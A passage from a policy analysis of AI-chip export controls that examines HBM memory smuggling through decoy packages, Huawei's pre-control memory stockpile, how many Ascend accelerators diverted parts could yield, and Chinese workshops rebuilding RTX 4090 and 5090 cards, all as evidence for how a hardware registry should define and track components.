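Nine months later, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* described a technique of this kind that had begun to spread among smugglers. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises the route. One smuggler runs a chip design firm whose processors are too weak for any data centre to buy. TechRadar explains that the firm gives him a reason to order good memory in volume. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia join Samsung and SK Hynix memory to the processors, and the packages go to Hong Kong under the processor's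 export code. Couriers and commuters then carry them into mainland China, where workshops separate the memory from the processors, breaking many of the stacks.

US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so sending the packages there does not in itself avoid a licence. They avoid one because of how the processor is classified. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* (2026), the smuggler has to deal with South Korean as well as US controls, and the packages get through because the rules depend only on the processor's performance.

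A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that a single HBM3E unit now cost about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. 한 (2026), in *삼성·SK HBM, 중국서 4000달러에 거래"…미국 수출통제 뚫은 밀수 시장*, calculates that the six to eight stacks in a typical accelerator would cost $24,000 to $32,000 at that price. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has only four stacks, according to Epoch AI, so its memory would cost $16,000, still close to the $20,000 or so that Epoch AI assumes for the entire accelerator.

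At such prices, smugglers can tolerate heavy breakage. If a smuggler paid $500 for each stack and one in four survived, each usable stack would cost $2,000 before packaging and transport, half the broker's quote. The real purchase prices and survival rates are unknown, but an inspector should not assume that a method is rare because it is wasteful.

Huawei's customers are reportedly the main buyers of the diverted memory. According to Stan, Huawei has told some of them that its next flagship accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to obtain the memory themselves. If so, anyone tracing diverted memory would have to follow purchases by many companies instead of one. Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. Both statements could be true even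 if the report is accurate, because it describes the memory makers selling to buyers other than Huawei.

The Information spoke to smugglers, Huawei customers and people familiar with Huawei's supply chain, which is better evidence than a distributor's revenue. But the account relies heavily on anonymous dealers, and TechRadar notes that it gives no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates. The Information itself called the extent of the smuggling unclear. The price suggests that buyers want more HBM3E than smugglers can deliver, but HBM is scarce worldwide, and one broker's quote is consistent with smuggling of either thousands of stacks or millions.

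The report casts doubt on Wang's claim that nobody can recover HBM this way, but it does not establish that anyone recovered memory from Faraday's packages.

### Stacks bought before the control began

Decoys probably supplied only a small part of the foreign memory in Huawei's accelerators. Chinese companies bought far more HBM as ordinary components before the control took effect. BIS had signalled for nine months that restrictions were coming, according to Grunewald and Akula, and then waited another 29 days after announcing the rule to enforce it.

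Some articles put these purchases at 13 million stacks. Others give 7 million or 11.4 million, which are both included in the 13 million.

| Where the stacks came from | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Grunewald and Akula, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, between announcement and enforcement | 7 million | 7 million |
| Samsung, at other times | 4.4 million | 6 million |
| Other suppliers and methods of shipment | 1.6 million | None listed |
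| Total | 13 million | 13 million |

Patel and colleagues attribute 11.4 million stacks to Samsung, including the 7 million, and reach 13 million by adding other suppliers and routes. Grunewald and Akula attribute all 13 million to Samsung, so the two accounts differ only on the origin of 1.6 million stacks. Bloomberg reported that TechInsights took apart samples of the Ascend 910C and found both Samsung and SK Hynix memory, which makes the account with more than one supplier easier to believe.

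That agreement on the total is weak confirmation, because later estimates appear to repeat the figure of 13 million that SemiAnalysis published in April 2025. The figure of 7 million may cover a longer period than the month usually attached to it. Patel and colleagues place it in the one-month gap, which would mean about 240,000 stacks a day, but they also write that Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter".

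It is also unclear how much of the memory Huawei received. In April 2025 Patel and colleagues attributed the whole stockpile to Huawei, but their September article describes it as China's. Grunewald and Akula name Baidu as another buyer. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. The only figure that does not come from SemiAnalysis is less precise. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that sources told CSIS that Huawei believed it had enough HBM for a year's production. CSIS suggested that much of this came from Samsung before the control, possibly through shell companies.

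Buying the memory in November 2024 was lawful for most Chinese companies. Huawei's place on the Entity List complicated its purchases, which would explain why it might have used intermediaries. Grunewald and Akula value the 7 million stacks at more than $1 billion, or upwards of $140 each. The Shenzhen broker's $4,000 quote was for much newer memory, so the control alone does not explain the price difference.

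This stockpile creates the same difficulty for a registry as the accelerators already in use before Shavit's directory could begin. The stacks entered China as loose parts, and nobody outside the country has a list of who holds them. A laboratory that opens a 910C cannot tell from the type of memory whether Huawei bought a stack in 2024 or somebody recovered it from a decoy in 2025. The stack's serial number might settle the question if the memory maker were willing to match it to a sale. The problem will shrink as companies use up the old stacks. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026, which would also increase demand for smuggled memory.

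### Why a performance threshold misses decoys

The obvious way to define which products a registry covers is by computing performance, as in the limits in 3A090. A decoy package falls below any such limit, so its maker would not have to register it. If a Chinese company later joins the recovered memory to logic dies that were also never registered, no registry entry will be linked to the resulting accelerator. Lowering the threshold would cover phones and ordinary servers long before it covered the weakest processor that a smuggler could use in a decoy.

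The foundry rule does not solve this. If its transistor count excludes memory, as the limit for packages with HBM implies, a packager could truthfully attest that a decoy is below the limit. The November 2026 changes block this route only for designers that are located in the countries they name or have owners there, so a locally owned decoy designer in South Korea or Taiwan could still use it.

BIS could instead enforce the words "dominant function" more strictly. This might need only published guidance, and it would help prosecutors once they had found a decoy. But a registry needs a test that a packager can apply to every product in advance. Memory's share of a product's cost would be a poor test. Memory makes up about half the production cost of a genuine accelerator, so the threshold would have to be well above half, and the exporter would supply the prices.

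### Classing a package by its memory

A more promising approach is to classify a package by the memory it holds. A package with controlled HBM would then enter the registry and need a licence for China, even if its processor were very weak. This rule would have covered the alleged Faraday packages and those in The Information's report. Memory is also easier to check than performance, because an inspector can count the stacks in an X-ray image without switching the package on.

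The density formula that BIS already uses for stacks fails for a whole accelerator. Nvidia's H100 has a memory bandwidth of about 3,350 gigabytes per second. Its density would fall below 2 if its package covered more than 1,675 square millimetres, a square about 41 millimetres on each side, and the actual package is larger than that. The formula would therefore miss both decoys and the accelerators that the registry exists to record. Measuring the number of stacks or their total capacity would avoid this problem, because neither shrinks as the package grows.

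Counting stacks would cover some harmless products. Certain network chips and programmable processors use HBM, and BIS noted in 2024 that some HBM goes into consumer electronics. Exempting every package with one or two stacks would exclude most of these products, but a smuggler could then put one stack in each package and order more of the cheap processors. It would be safer to exempt particular products after examining them, or designers BIS has already approved. The foundry rule's separate transistor limits are a precedent for treating packages with HBM differently.

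Even a good definition has to be applied honestly, and a smuggler who now declares a decoy as an ordinary processor could keep doing so after the rule changed. The packager is better placed to notice a decoy, since it receives the stacks and knows what it attaches them to. If packagers had to register each package containing HBM before shipping it, the check would not rely on the exporter's description. It would still fail if the packager were part of the scheme, unless somebody compared its registrations with the memory makers' deliveries.

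Grunewald and Akula propose a lighter measure, in which BIS would warn chipmakers, packagers and other suppliers to watch for orders in which buyers could easily remove advanced HBM after export. They also support rewards for whistleblowers, as in the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that two senators introduced in April 2025. These measures suit the problem because the engineers who handle an order should find it strange if it pairs expensive memory with a nearly worthless processor. Their weakness is that the companies receiving the warnings also profit from the orders.

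Pressure for stronger duties on chip companies has grown since The Information's report. EconoTimes' *Yonsei professor says Nvidia case exposes US export control gap* (2026) reported that Bong Young-shik, a professor at Yonsei University in Seoul, said in late November 2026 that US officials were discussing whether to hold chip companies responsible for illegal exports under rules modelled on banking law. On 4 December, *젠슨 황發 거세지는 中 수출 통제…삼성·SK도 영향권* (장, 2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had acknowledged at a hearing for the first time that people had smuggled AI chips to China. 장 expected the resulting pressure for tighter controls to also affect Samsung and SK Hynix.

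Banking rules require banks to know their customers and report suspicious transactions. A similar duty could work well for HBM because so few companies make it, and a maker can refuse to supply a buyer whose products make no commercial sense. But the maker may not deal with that buyer directly. In the alleged CoAsia route, Samsung sold to a distributor, and the stacks passed through a design company and a packager before leaving for China, so Samsung would have had to ask about all three companies.

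## How many accelerators a stock of parts could make

How much unregistered parts matter depends on how many working accelerators someone could build from them. An accelerator needs both dies and memory, so an inspector who learns that parts are missing needs to know which of the two would run out first.

### The calculation

For one accelerator design over a given period, the number of working units is

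*N* = *y* × min(*D*/*d*, *S*/*s*, *I*/*i*, *P*)

*D* is the number of working logic dies of the right design, and *d* is the number each unit needs. *S* and *s* are the same quantities for HBM stacks, and *I* and *i* for interposers. *P* is the number of packaging slots, or packages that the available lines can assemble in the period. The smallest of *D*/*d*, *S*/*s*, *I*/*i* and *P* is the number of packages someone could start building. Multiplying that number by the packaging yield *y*, the share of assembled packages that work, gives the number of working packages.

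Packaging yield is different from wafer yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. A count of good dies already reflects wafer yield, so applying it again would undercount the accelerators. The formula assumes that no parts can be recovered from a failed package.

A part counts only if it fits the accelerator's design. According to Epoch AI, the stacks that Samsung sold before the HBM control are 16-gigabyte stacks of an older generation, while the smaller version of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT needs 24-gigabyte stacks. The old stacks therefore count towards *S* for the 910C but not for the 950DT.

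A missing part increases its holder's output only if the holder is short of that part. When dies are the limit, each extra die adds *y*/*d* of an accelerator, or about a third of a 910C, and an extra stack adds nothing. An inspector shouldn't dismiss a missing part just because its holder has too many today, since dies and stacks keep for years in proper storage and the holder can run short of that part later.

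### The Ascend 910C

Each 910C needs two dies and eight memory stacks. The 2.9 million dies in SemiAnalysis's estimate are enough for 1.45 million assemblies, and 13 million stacks are enough for 1.63 million. If interposers and packaging lines are plentiful, the supply of dies limits production, and a 70% yield gives about 1.0 million working accelerators. Patel et al. and Grunewald and Akula both write that the memory is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, but that figure doesn't account for packaging losses.

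Grunewald and Akula assumed a 70% yield for Chinese accelerators in general. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites industry sources who put the yield at about 75% for the 910C in early 2025, and Epoch AI assumes 80%. These yields would raise the result to 1.09 or 1.16 million accelerators, so uncertainty about yield matters less than uncertainty about the number of dies.

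The value of Sophgo's order provides a rough check on that number. CSIS calculates that about 80 dies of this size fit on a wafer. If a 7-nanometre wafer cost about $10,000, a common estimate, $500 million bought 50,000 wafers with room for 4 million dies. Producing 2.9 million good dies would require a yield of about 72%, and 2 million would require 50%. Both yields are possible for a process TSMC had run for years, so the check doesn't settle which estimate is right, but it makes a figure far above 3 million unlikely.

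The table repeats the calculation with the lower published estimates. The lower memory figure is Epoch AI's assumption about Huawei's share of the 13 million stacks. The last two rows add a million dies from the Chinese foundry SMIC as an illustration.

| Dies | Stacks | Assemblies that dies allow | Assemblies that memory allows | Working 910Cs at 70% yield | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 million | 13 million | 1.45 million | 1.63 million | 1.0 million | Dies |
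| 2 million | 10.4 million | 1.0 million | 1.3 million | 0.7 million | Dies |
| 2.9 million | 10.4 million | 1.45 million | 1.3 million | 0.9 million | Memory |
| 3.9 million | 13 million | 1.95 million | 1.63 million | 1.1 million | Memory |
| 3.9 million | 10.4 million | 1.95 million | 1.3 million | 0.9 million | Memory |

Even the lowest of these results is seven times the 100,000 chips in the larger of Baker's hypothetical treaty violations. The smaller violation involves 10,000 chips. Making that many working 910Cs would take about 29,000 dies and 114,000 memory stacks, which is about 1% of the dies and less than 1% of the memory in the larger estimates. A registry's component balance would therefore have to be accurate to within about 1% to reveal a diversion of this size.

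These totals are small compared with world production. A 910C has roughly 80% of an H100's computing speed on paper, according to an analysis reported by TrendForce, so a million 910Cs would equal about 800,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's 2026 output to equal 23 million H100s. The diverted parts could support several very large training projects, but they would not bring Huawei's output close to Nvidia's.

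### Comparison with Huawei's output

SemiAnalysis's production figures fit this calculation well. Patel and colleagues there count 507,000 Ascends for 2024, most of them 910Bs, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. A 910B uses one die and four memory stacks, so it counts as half a 910C. If the other 2025 units are all 910Bs, the two years' shipments equal between 0.98 and 1.1 million 910Cs, depending on the 2024 mix.

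At a 70% yield, those shipments would have used 11.2 to 12.7 million stacks, nearly the whole stockpile. This is consistent with Patel and colleagues' forecast that China would run short of foreign memory by the end of 2025, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because SemiAnalysis produced the die, memory and shipment figures, and some of the shipped units contained SMIC dies.

Other reporting puts 2025 output at less than half of SemiAnalysis's figure. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025), people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Huawei planned about 600,000 910Cs for 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. If Bloomberg's sources were right, Huawei may have entered 2026 with a large stock of unused dies and memory. Because the output estimates differ so much, an inspector can't work out how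 many loose parts remain by subtracting published output from published stockpiles.

### How memory becomes the limit

SMIC can replace the diverted dies much faster than anyone in China can replace the foreign memory. A stock of 2.9 million dies and 13 million memory stacks would run short of memory once SMIC added more than 350,000 dies. CSIS's sources said in early 2025 that only about 20% of the Ascend dies on an SMIC wafer were fully functional, or 16 per wafer. At that yield, SMIC would need about 22,000 wafers to make 350,000 good dies, and it was already making 20,000 7-nanometre wafers a month. The Financial Times reported a yield of about 40%, which would halve the number of wafers needed, but CSIS's sources disputed that figure.

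SMIC planned to reach 50,000 of these wafers a month by the end of 2025. If it used them all for Ascend dies, it could supply 400,000 pairs a month, which would need 3.2 million stacks. At that rate, the stockpile would last four months. CSIS considers it unlikely that all the wafers would go to Ascend dies, because Huawei also needs them for phones and other products. But using a tenth of the capacity for Ascend dies would still require 3.8 million stacks a year, well above what most analysts expected Chinese memory makers to produce in 2026.

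Forecasts of that production have varied widely. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. In February 2026 Grunewald and Akula guessed 7 million "dies", enough for 600,000 accelerators. Their figures are consistent only if "dies" means stacks, because 7 million separate memory dies, stacked eight high, would make fewer than 80,000 working accelerators.

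The higher forecast now looks too optimistic. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relays an October 2026 Reuters report that CXMT planned to start producing HBM3E, the generation in many current Nvidia accelerators. Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's chips worked, according to the report, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. A month later, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei was shipping accelerators with Huawei-branded HBM but had not said who made the memory, so outsiders can't tell how much of its supply is domestic.

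The low yields have several causes, since a stack depends on the memory dies, the base die that carries signals in and out, and the bonding that joins the layers (Zakaria 2025, *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*). CXMT was adopting a bonding method that handles heat well but tends to warp thin dies, and some experts expected its yield for HBM3, the previous generation, to stay below 40% until late 2026. Zakaria considers this difficulty temporary. China's lack of the most advanced lithography machines should matter more for later generations.

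In Epoch AI's model for 2026, a shortage of memory limits production. The model starts with the 10.4 million memory stacks Huawei may have received and subtracts about 7.6 million for accelerators made in late 2024 and 2025. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 working 910Cs at an 80% yield. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because it thinks smuggled memory replaced part of the stockpile in 2025.

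| Ascend model | Memory in Epoch AI's model | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Remaining stockpile, stretched by memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The total of 1.5 million is close to double the 2025 output, but half of it comes from the 950PR. Epoch AI infers that the 950PR uses memory similar to that in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The 950PR has the same memory capacity as the 910C but half the bandwidth. Huawei sells it for the stage of running an AI model that processes the user's input, which needs less bandwidth than generating the answer.

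A test based on a package's HBM would catch decoys but miss a genuine accelerator like the 950PR. A registry therefore also needs a computing test, so that it includes any product that meets either one.

Prices also suggest that memory is the scarce part, though they can't show how short Huawei is of HBM in particular. In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). This is well above the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed. TrendForce reports that the price of the 910C's board also rose, from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. But memory of all kinds was expensive in 2026, and the price of the 950PR, which probably has no HBM, rose by about 30% too.

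### Interposers and packaging lines

Interposers are the easiest of these parts to make. They usually hold only wiring, so a foundry can produce them on an older line that could never make the logic die. The 910C uses two interposers, joined through the substrate underneath, according to the analysis relayed by TrendForce. Each needs to carry only one logic die and four memory stacks, about 1,100 square millimetres of silicon. In 2024 the Chinese packager SJSemi presented an interposer of roughly 2,500 square millimetres, three times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once.

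An interposer has to match the design of the logic die because its wiring must meet thousands of contacts in exact positions, including 1,024 data connections for each memory stack of the generation the 910C uses. Any working interposer made for the 910B's die will accept any die of that design, but an interposer made for an H100 will not. The memory side is more flexible, because the industry standard fixes the layout of a stack's contacts within each generation.

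A stray interposer is of little use without the matching dies. But nobody orders 100,000 interposers for a particular accelerator unless they plan to assemble it, so the foundry's order records could give an inspector a separate estimate of how many packages a customer intends to build.

Outside China, TSMC assembles most advanced accelerators. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology research firm, expected only about 8% of high-end cloud accelerators to use packaging like TSMC's from other companies in 2025. Amkor, an American chip-packaging company, had orders from Nvidia. SemiAnalysis considers a new Intel packaging method the most credible alternative to TSMC's for very large packages and expects Google to use it. Anyone with diverted parts outside China would therefore have few packagers to choose from, and each would risk losing other customers by taking the work.

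SJSemi, also called SJ Semiconductor, is the main supplier inside China. SMIC and JCET, China's largest packaging company, founded it in 2014. SMIC sold its stake in 2021, which many observers saw as an attempt to protect the packager from US restrictions, according to The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China’s race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026). Packages that combine several dies brought in 5% of SJSemi's revenue in 2022 and more than 56% by mid-2025.

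SJSemi had about 85% of China's market for packaging on interposers in 2024, but only 8% of the world's, according to TrendForce's *China OSAT SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Raises RMB 5B in IPO* (2026). One customer, which SJSemi has not identified, accounted for 74% of its revenue in the first half of 2025. Huawei is an obvious candidate, since DIGITIMES reports that SJSemi has orders from it.

China is adding advanced packaging capacity quickly. Companies announced nearly ten large projects between May and July 2026, worth almost 40 billion yuan, according to TrendForce's *Chinese Advanced Packaging Firms Kicks-Start a New Round of Capacity Expansion* (2026). Yicai's *China's Biggest Chip Packaging Firm JCET Soars on USD1.2 Billion Expansion* (2026) reports that JCET plans to spend 7.8 billion yuan on a plant in Shanghai. SJSemi has started building a 10-billion-yuan plant there, according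 to DIGITIMES's *China advanced packaging maker SJ Semiconductor starts US$1.5bn 3DIC project*. New plants take time to equip, so these projects matter more for capacity in 2028 than in 2026.

US controls are unlikely to stop the expansion. Asia Times describes packaging as relatively immune because Chinese companies already have a large market share and sophisticated technology. Epoch AI says the controls don't explicitly cover many of the machines that bond dies together.

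Chinese packagers don't publish how many accelerators they can assemble each month, so the last term in the formula has no good public estimate, but past output gives a minimum. If Huawei shipped 805,000 Ascends in 2025 at a 70% yield, its packagers must have assembled about 1.15 million packages. That rate would use up most of the diverted dies in about a year. Packaging could still become the limit later, because Huawei plans to put more silicon into each package, which gives more chances for something to fail.

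### Why a stray Nvidia die is harder to use

Huawei could use the TSMC dies because they matched its own Ascend design. It knew where every contact was, and it had the test programs and software that ran on the finished product. A company that obtained bare Nvidia dies would have none of this, even though a working Nvidia accelerator would be worth more to most buyers.

To build accelerators, a holder of H100 dies would first need the right memory, plus an interposer and substrate that match the dies' contacts, whose layout Nvidia does not publish. A logic die contains circuits built for particular generations of HBM, so the holder could not use whatever stacks were available. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia is developing custom HBM in which the base die takes over some of the memory control from the logic die. A logic die designed that way would need stacks made specially for Nvidia, so suitable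 memory will become harder to obtain.

The processor also has to start, and recent Nvidia processors run only firmware with Nvidia's digital signature. Somebody could copy genuine firmware from a finished board, but it is written for a processor that Nvidia has already configured. A die diverted before the factory wrote its permanent settings and cryptographic key may not start. Drivers are a smaller obstacle because anyone can download them, but they are also written for products that Nvidia sells.

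Test data may be the hardest thing to replace. Without the wafer map or Nvidia's test program, the holder would not know which dies work or which defective compute blocks to switch off. It could package every die untested, but each failure might waste five or more expensive memory stacks.

These barriers are lower for an insider, such as a packaging contractor that already has the interposers and test programs for its legitimate work. But no published account describes anyone making a working accelerator from loose Nvidia dies. Finished packages are easier for smugglers to use because they already contain tested dies and matching memory and need only a board.

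For an inspector at a plant that packages Nvidia's processors, missing memory is more worrying than missing dies, because standard HBM stacks also work in other companies' accelerators that use the same generation of HBM. Custom stacks would be less useful to a thief, so this difference should shrink as Nvidia adopts them.

### Which parts to watch

The parts also differ in how easily an inspector could count them. Analysts already try to count them from outside the factories. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components Documentation* describes quarterly estimates of the advanced logic wafers, TSMC packaging and HBM that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in 2024 and 2025. A registry could compare its totals with such estimates, but they cover only the largest designers and would not reveal diversion through a smaller company such as Sophgo.

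The ranking below applies to Chinese accelerator makers in December 2026. A rank of 1 means the scarcest part, the hardest to replace, or the easiest to count.

| Part | Scarcity | Difficulty of substitution | Ease of counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM stacks | 1: Chinese makers do not yet produce them in volume | 2: slower memory works, but only in a redesigned accelerator | 1: three companies make nearly all of them, and each stack can carry a serial number |
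| Logic dies | 2: SMIC makes them, at low yield | 1: the interposer, firmware and software all depend on the die's design | 2: foundries map every die, but customers may misdescribe them |
| Packaging slots | 3: several Chinese companies are expanding | 4: another capable packager can do the work | 4: capacity is an estimate until packages leave the line |
| Interposers | 4: older production lines can make them | 3: a foundry can make more, but only to fit one die design | 3: wafer records exist, but a silicon interposer cannot store a number electronically |

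## Boards and graphics cards rebuilt around removed processors

A tested package needs only a board to become a working accelerator again, and a local factory can make boards far more easily than dies or memory. The package does all the computing, while the board converts the server's power supply to the roughly one volt the processor needs, holds the package against a cooler and carries its connections to other processors. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so its board must deliver hundreds of amperes at that voltage. Many inventories rely on the serial number printed on the board, so an old processor on a new board can appear to be a different one.

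### Which boards a local factory can replace

Nvidia sells the H100 either as a module for a baseboard or as an add-in card, which fits a standard slot.

| Hardware | What it adds | Could a local factory replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Module | Power regulators, a mount for the cooler, connectors to the baseboard | Yes in principle, but Nvidia does not publish the layout of the contacts |
| Baseboard | Fast links between modules, usually through switch chips | The board itself, but not Nvidia's switch chips |
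| Add-in card | Power regulators, a cooler, a slot connector and, on graphics cards, the memory | Yes; workshops in China buy such boards ready-made |
| Server | Ordinary processors, network cards, power supplies and fans | Yes; Chinese companies already make servers |

Local boards are weakest at linking processors to one another. An H100 module can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with the others on its baseboard, compared with 128 through a standard slot. A factory that copied this baseboard would still have to obtain Nvidia's switch chips. A smaller board could do without them, since Nvidia's four-module H100 baseboard connects the modules directly. AMD's accelerators use a module format with a public specification, which makes a substitute baseboard easier to design.

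Complete systems seem hard to smuggle. Vinci Chow, a professor in Hong Kong, said so in *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), a film by the hardware-review YouTube channel Gamers Nexus, and thought that smugglers almost certainly move processors one at a time. Someone who collects loose modules this way still needs baseboards to put them on.

The best-documented board swaps involve Nvidia's gaming graphics cards, which can also run AI models. These cards use separate memory chips instead of HBM. The card maker solders the chips onto the board around the processor, so a workshop can fit more of them if it has a board with enough room. An H100's memory is inside the processor package, so a new board can't add to it.

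### The 48-gigabyte RTX 4090

Nvidia sells the RTX 4090 graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and doesn't make a 48-gigabyte version. US rules bar the card from export to China without a licence. In 2025 Gamers Nexus filmed a repair shop in Zhengzhou, in central China, converting a 24-gigabyte card to 48 gigabytes. The donor card worked but had been repaired six times, and the technicians expected its board to fail again. They moved the processor and the original memory to a new board, then added another 24 gigabytes. A third-party supplier had designed the board for this purpose and delivered it with the power components already installed.

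The job took about two hours, and the shop put its success rate at 99%. Rebuilt cards sold for around 20,000 yuan, or $2,800. Customers who wanted them for AI ordered 10 or 20 at a time, and the shop assumed these larger orders went into servers. The shop tested about 50 cards a day, including ordinary repairs. Gamers Nexus gives no total for conversions.

Other prices from that year are similar or higher. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* reported prices of 20,000 to 40,000 yuan for 48-gigabyte versions of the 4090D, a slower model that Nvidia made for China. Nvidia may have sold a rebuilt card's processor to China lawfully, so the card alone is not evidence of smuggling. An inspector has to identify the processor before drawing any conclusion.

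Gamers Nexus also describes a buyer in the western United States who drove from seller to seller with a test computer in his car. He paid $2,000 for any working 4090 and sold the cards to China, which US law forbids without a licence. He preferred them to the newer RTX 5090 because workshops could double their memory. He made just under $300 a card before petrol and hotels, which implies he sold each for about $2,300. If the workshops bought cards at that price, about $500 was left for the new board, the extra memory, the labour and everyone else's profit.

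The film's introduction says this man strips cards and ships the processors, but its later account is somewhat different. He looked for ways to get the cards into China and had considered carrying them in luggage. Gamers Nexus understood that some people in his position remove the bulky cooler and ship the board with the processor still attached. If so, the original board and its serial number also cross the border, and the processor is not removed until it reaches a Chinese workshop. Customs officers could still match the serial number to a registry if they found the parcel.

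### The RTX 5090 conversions

Workshops were already moving 4090 processors to new boards in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*. They did this mainly to make the cards fit into servers at the time. Gaming cards have large coolers with several fans, while the replacement boards use a compact cooler that blows hot air out of the chassis.

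Factories later applied the same method to the RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory. A video in TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* shows robotic arms removing processors and automated machines placing them on boards only two slots wide. The new boards have the power connector at the far end, where it is easier to reach in a server rack, but they don't change how the processor works.

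Schräer's *China* (2026) describes new footage, which appeared in October 2026, of a professionally organised workshop taking apart cards from Asus, Gigabyte, PNY and Nvidia. Nvidia is not allowed to sell the standard 5090 in China, but Schräer notes that the video doesn't prove where the cards came from or that anyone broke export rules. On 3 November, HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína trükkös módszerrel kerüli meg a HBM-tilalmat* (2026) linked the dismantling to China's shortage of HBM. That explanation is plausible because the 5090 has a fast processor and uses no HBM.

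Nobody has published a reliable count of converted cards. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026) repeats a Tom's Hardware estimate, based on the leaked footage, of thousands a day. Schräer considers the number impossible to work out from the video. Even 2,000 a day would be 730,000 cards a year. By Nvidia's specifications, a 5090 has between a fifth and two-fifths of an H100's computing speed, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, so those cards would equal about 150,000 to 300,000 H100s. That would be a serious gap in a registry, though smaller than the gap left by Huawei's diverted dies. The workshops are also unlikely to keep up that rate, because Nvidia has reportedly stopped making the card.

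Prices at least confirm that 5090s are scarce. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026) found in mid-September that the cheapest US listings had passed $5,000, up from $1,999 at launch. By late October, according to Fox and Lion, card makers' own versions started at $8,500. A year earlier, the buyer in the Prius had said that he would lose money by sending 5090s to China, where a glut was pushing prices down. Conversion evidently depends on market conditions, so an inspector can't assume that the same card will be in demand next year.

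### An exempt card in an AI server

Suppose a registry covers every processor with at least half the computing speed of an H100, and every package that contains HBM. A 4090 has between a sixth and a third of an H100's speed and no HBM, so a gamer in Arizona who owns one doesn't have to register it. The gamer sells it for $2,000 to a travelling buyer, who sells it to a dealer in Hong Kong. A workshop in mainland China moves the processor to a 48-gigabyte board, and an AI company buys eight such cards for about $22,400 and puts them in one server.

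The server now has 384 gigabytes of graphics memory and the computing speed of 1.3 to 2.7 H100s. The whole server is well above the registry's threshold, although none of its parts has ever been above it. The new board did not make the processor any faster, so the rebuilt card is exempt too. A threshold of 48 gigabytes of memory would cover the rebuilt card, but only the workshop would know that the card had crossed it, and the workshop has no reason to report it.

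The eight cards communicate through ordinary slots, which makes them slower than an accelerator server for training large models. An eight-module H100 server also has 640 gigabytes of much faster memory. The cards are more useful for running models that fit on one or a few of them. A registry meant only to detect the largest training runs could reasonably omit a few thousand such cards, but not several hundred thousand.

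To close the gap, the registry would have to cover processors by die design instead of by finished product. Nvidia also uses the 4090's die design, AD102, in the L40S, a 48-gigabyte data-centre card. A registry that lists the L40S and exempts the 4090 separates two products that differ mainly in their boards, memory and settings, and a workshop can change the board and memory in an afternoon.

Nvidia would only need to record each AD102 processor at the factory, along with the card maker that bought it. It would not need to register every gamer, which would be intrusive and hard to enforce. Gamers Nexus says that Nvidia tracks gaming processors only as far as the sale to card makers, so some of the required information probably exists already. An inspector who later found a processor in a server could trace it to a card maker and perhaps to a batch, but not to the gamer who bought the card.

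### Identity on the board, the processor or both

If the registry did list the card, what an inspector could discover would depend on which identifier it used.

The printed serial number is the easiest identifier to check and to separate from the processor. The workshops of 2023 sold their empty boards and coolers second-hand, and similar boards have since reached buyers abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Used RTX 4090 from eBay shows up with no GPU chip* describes an Asus card that looked normal from outside but had neither processor nor memory. Northridge Fix, the repair shop that opened it, said it receives such cards all the time. In another case, a buyer removed the processor and memory from a working 4090 and returned the rest to the seller, and the returned card would have passed a serial number check.

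Markings on the package stay with the processor, but people forge them. Tom's Hardware's *Scam Nvidia RTX 4090 uses a relabeled RTX 3080 Ti GPU* describes a card with an older processor re-marked as a 4090. The two processors have the same contact layout, so the older one fits the newer board. Nasir (2026), in *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die*, reports a cruder plastic forgery with a marked production date in 2030. Labels on boxes are also unreliable. In 2025 TechPowerUp described photographs of unbranded 5090s beside boxes labeled 4090 and 4070, and suggested the labels might be meant to mislead.

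An electronic identifier inside the processor avoids these problems as long as the processor runs. But Nvidia offers its signature check only for the H100 and later data-centre processors, not for gaming cards such as the 4090, so an inspector checking one of those has to trust the identifier that the card's software displays on a computer the owner controls.

The third option is for the registry to record the board's serial number and the processor's electronic identifier as a pair. The table compares the options for a card whose processor has an identifier the inspector can trust.

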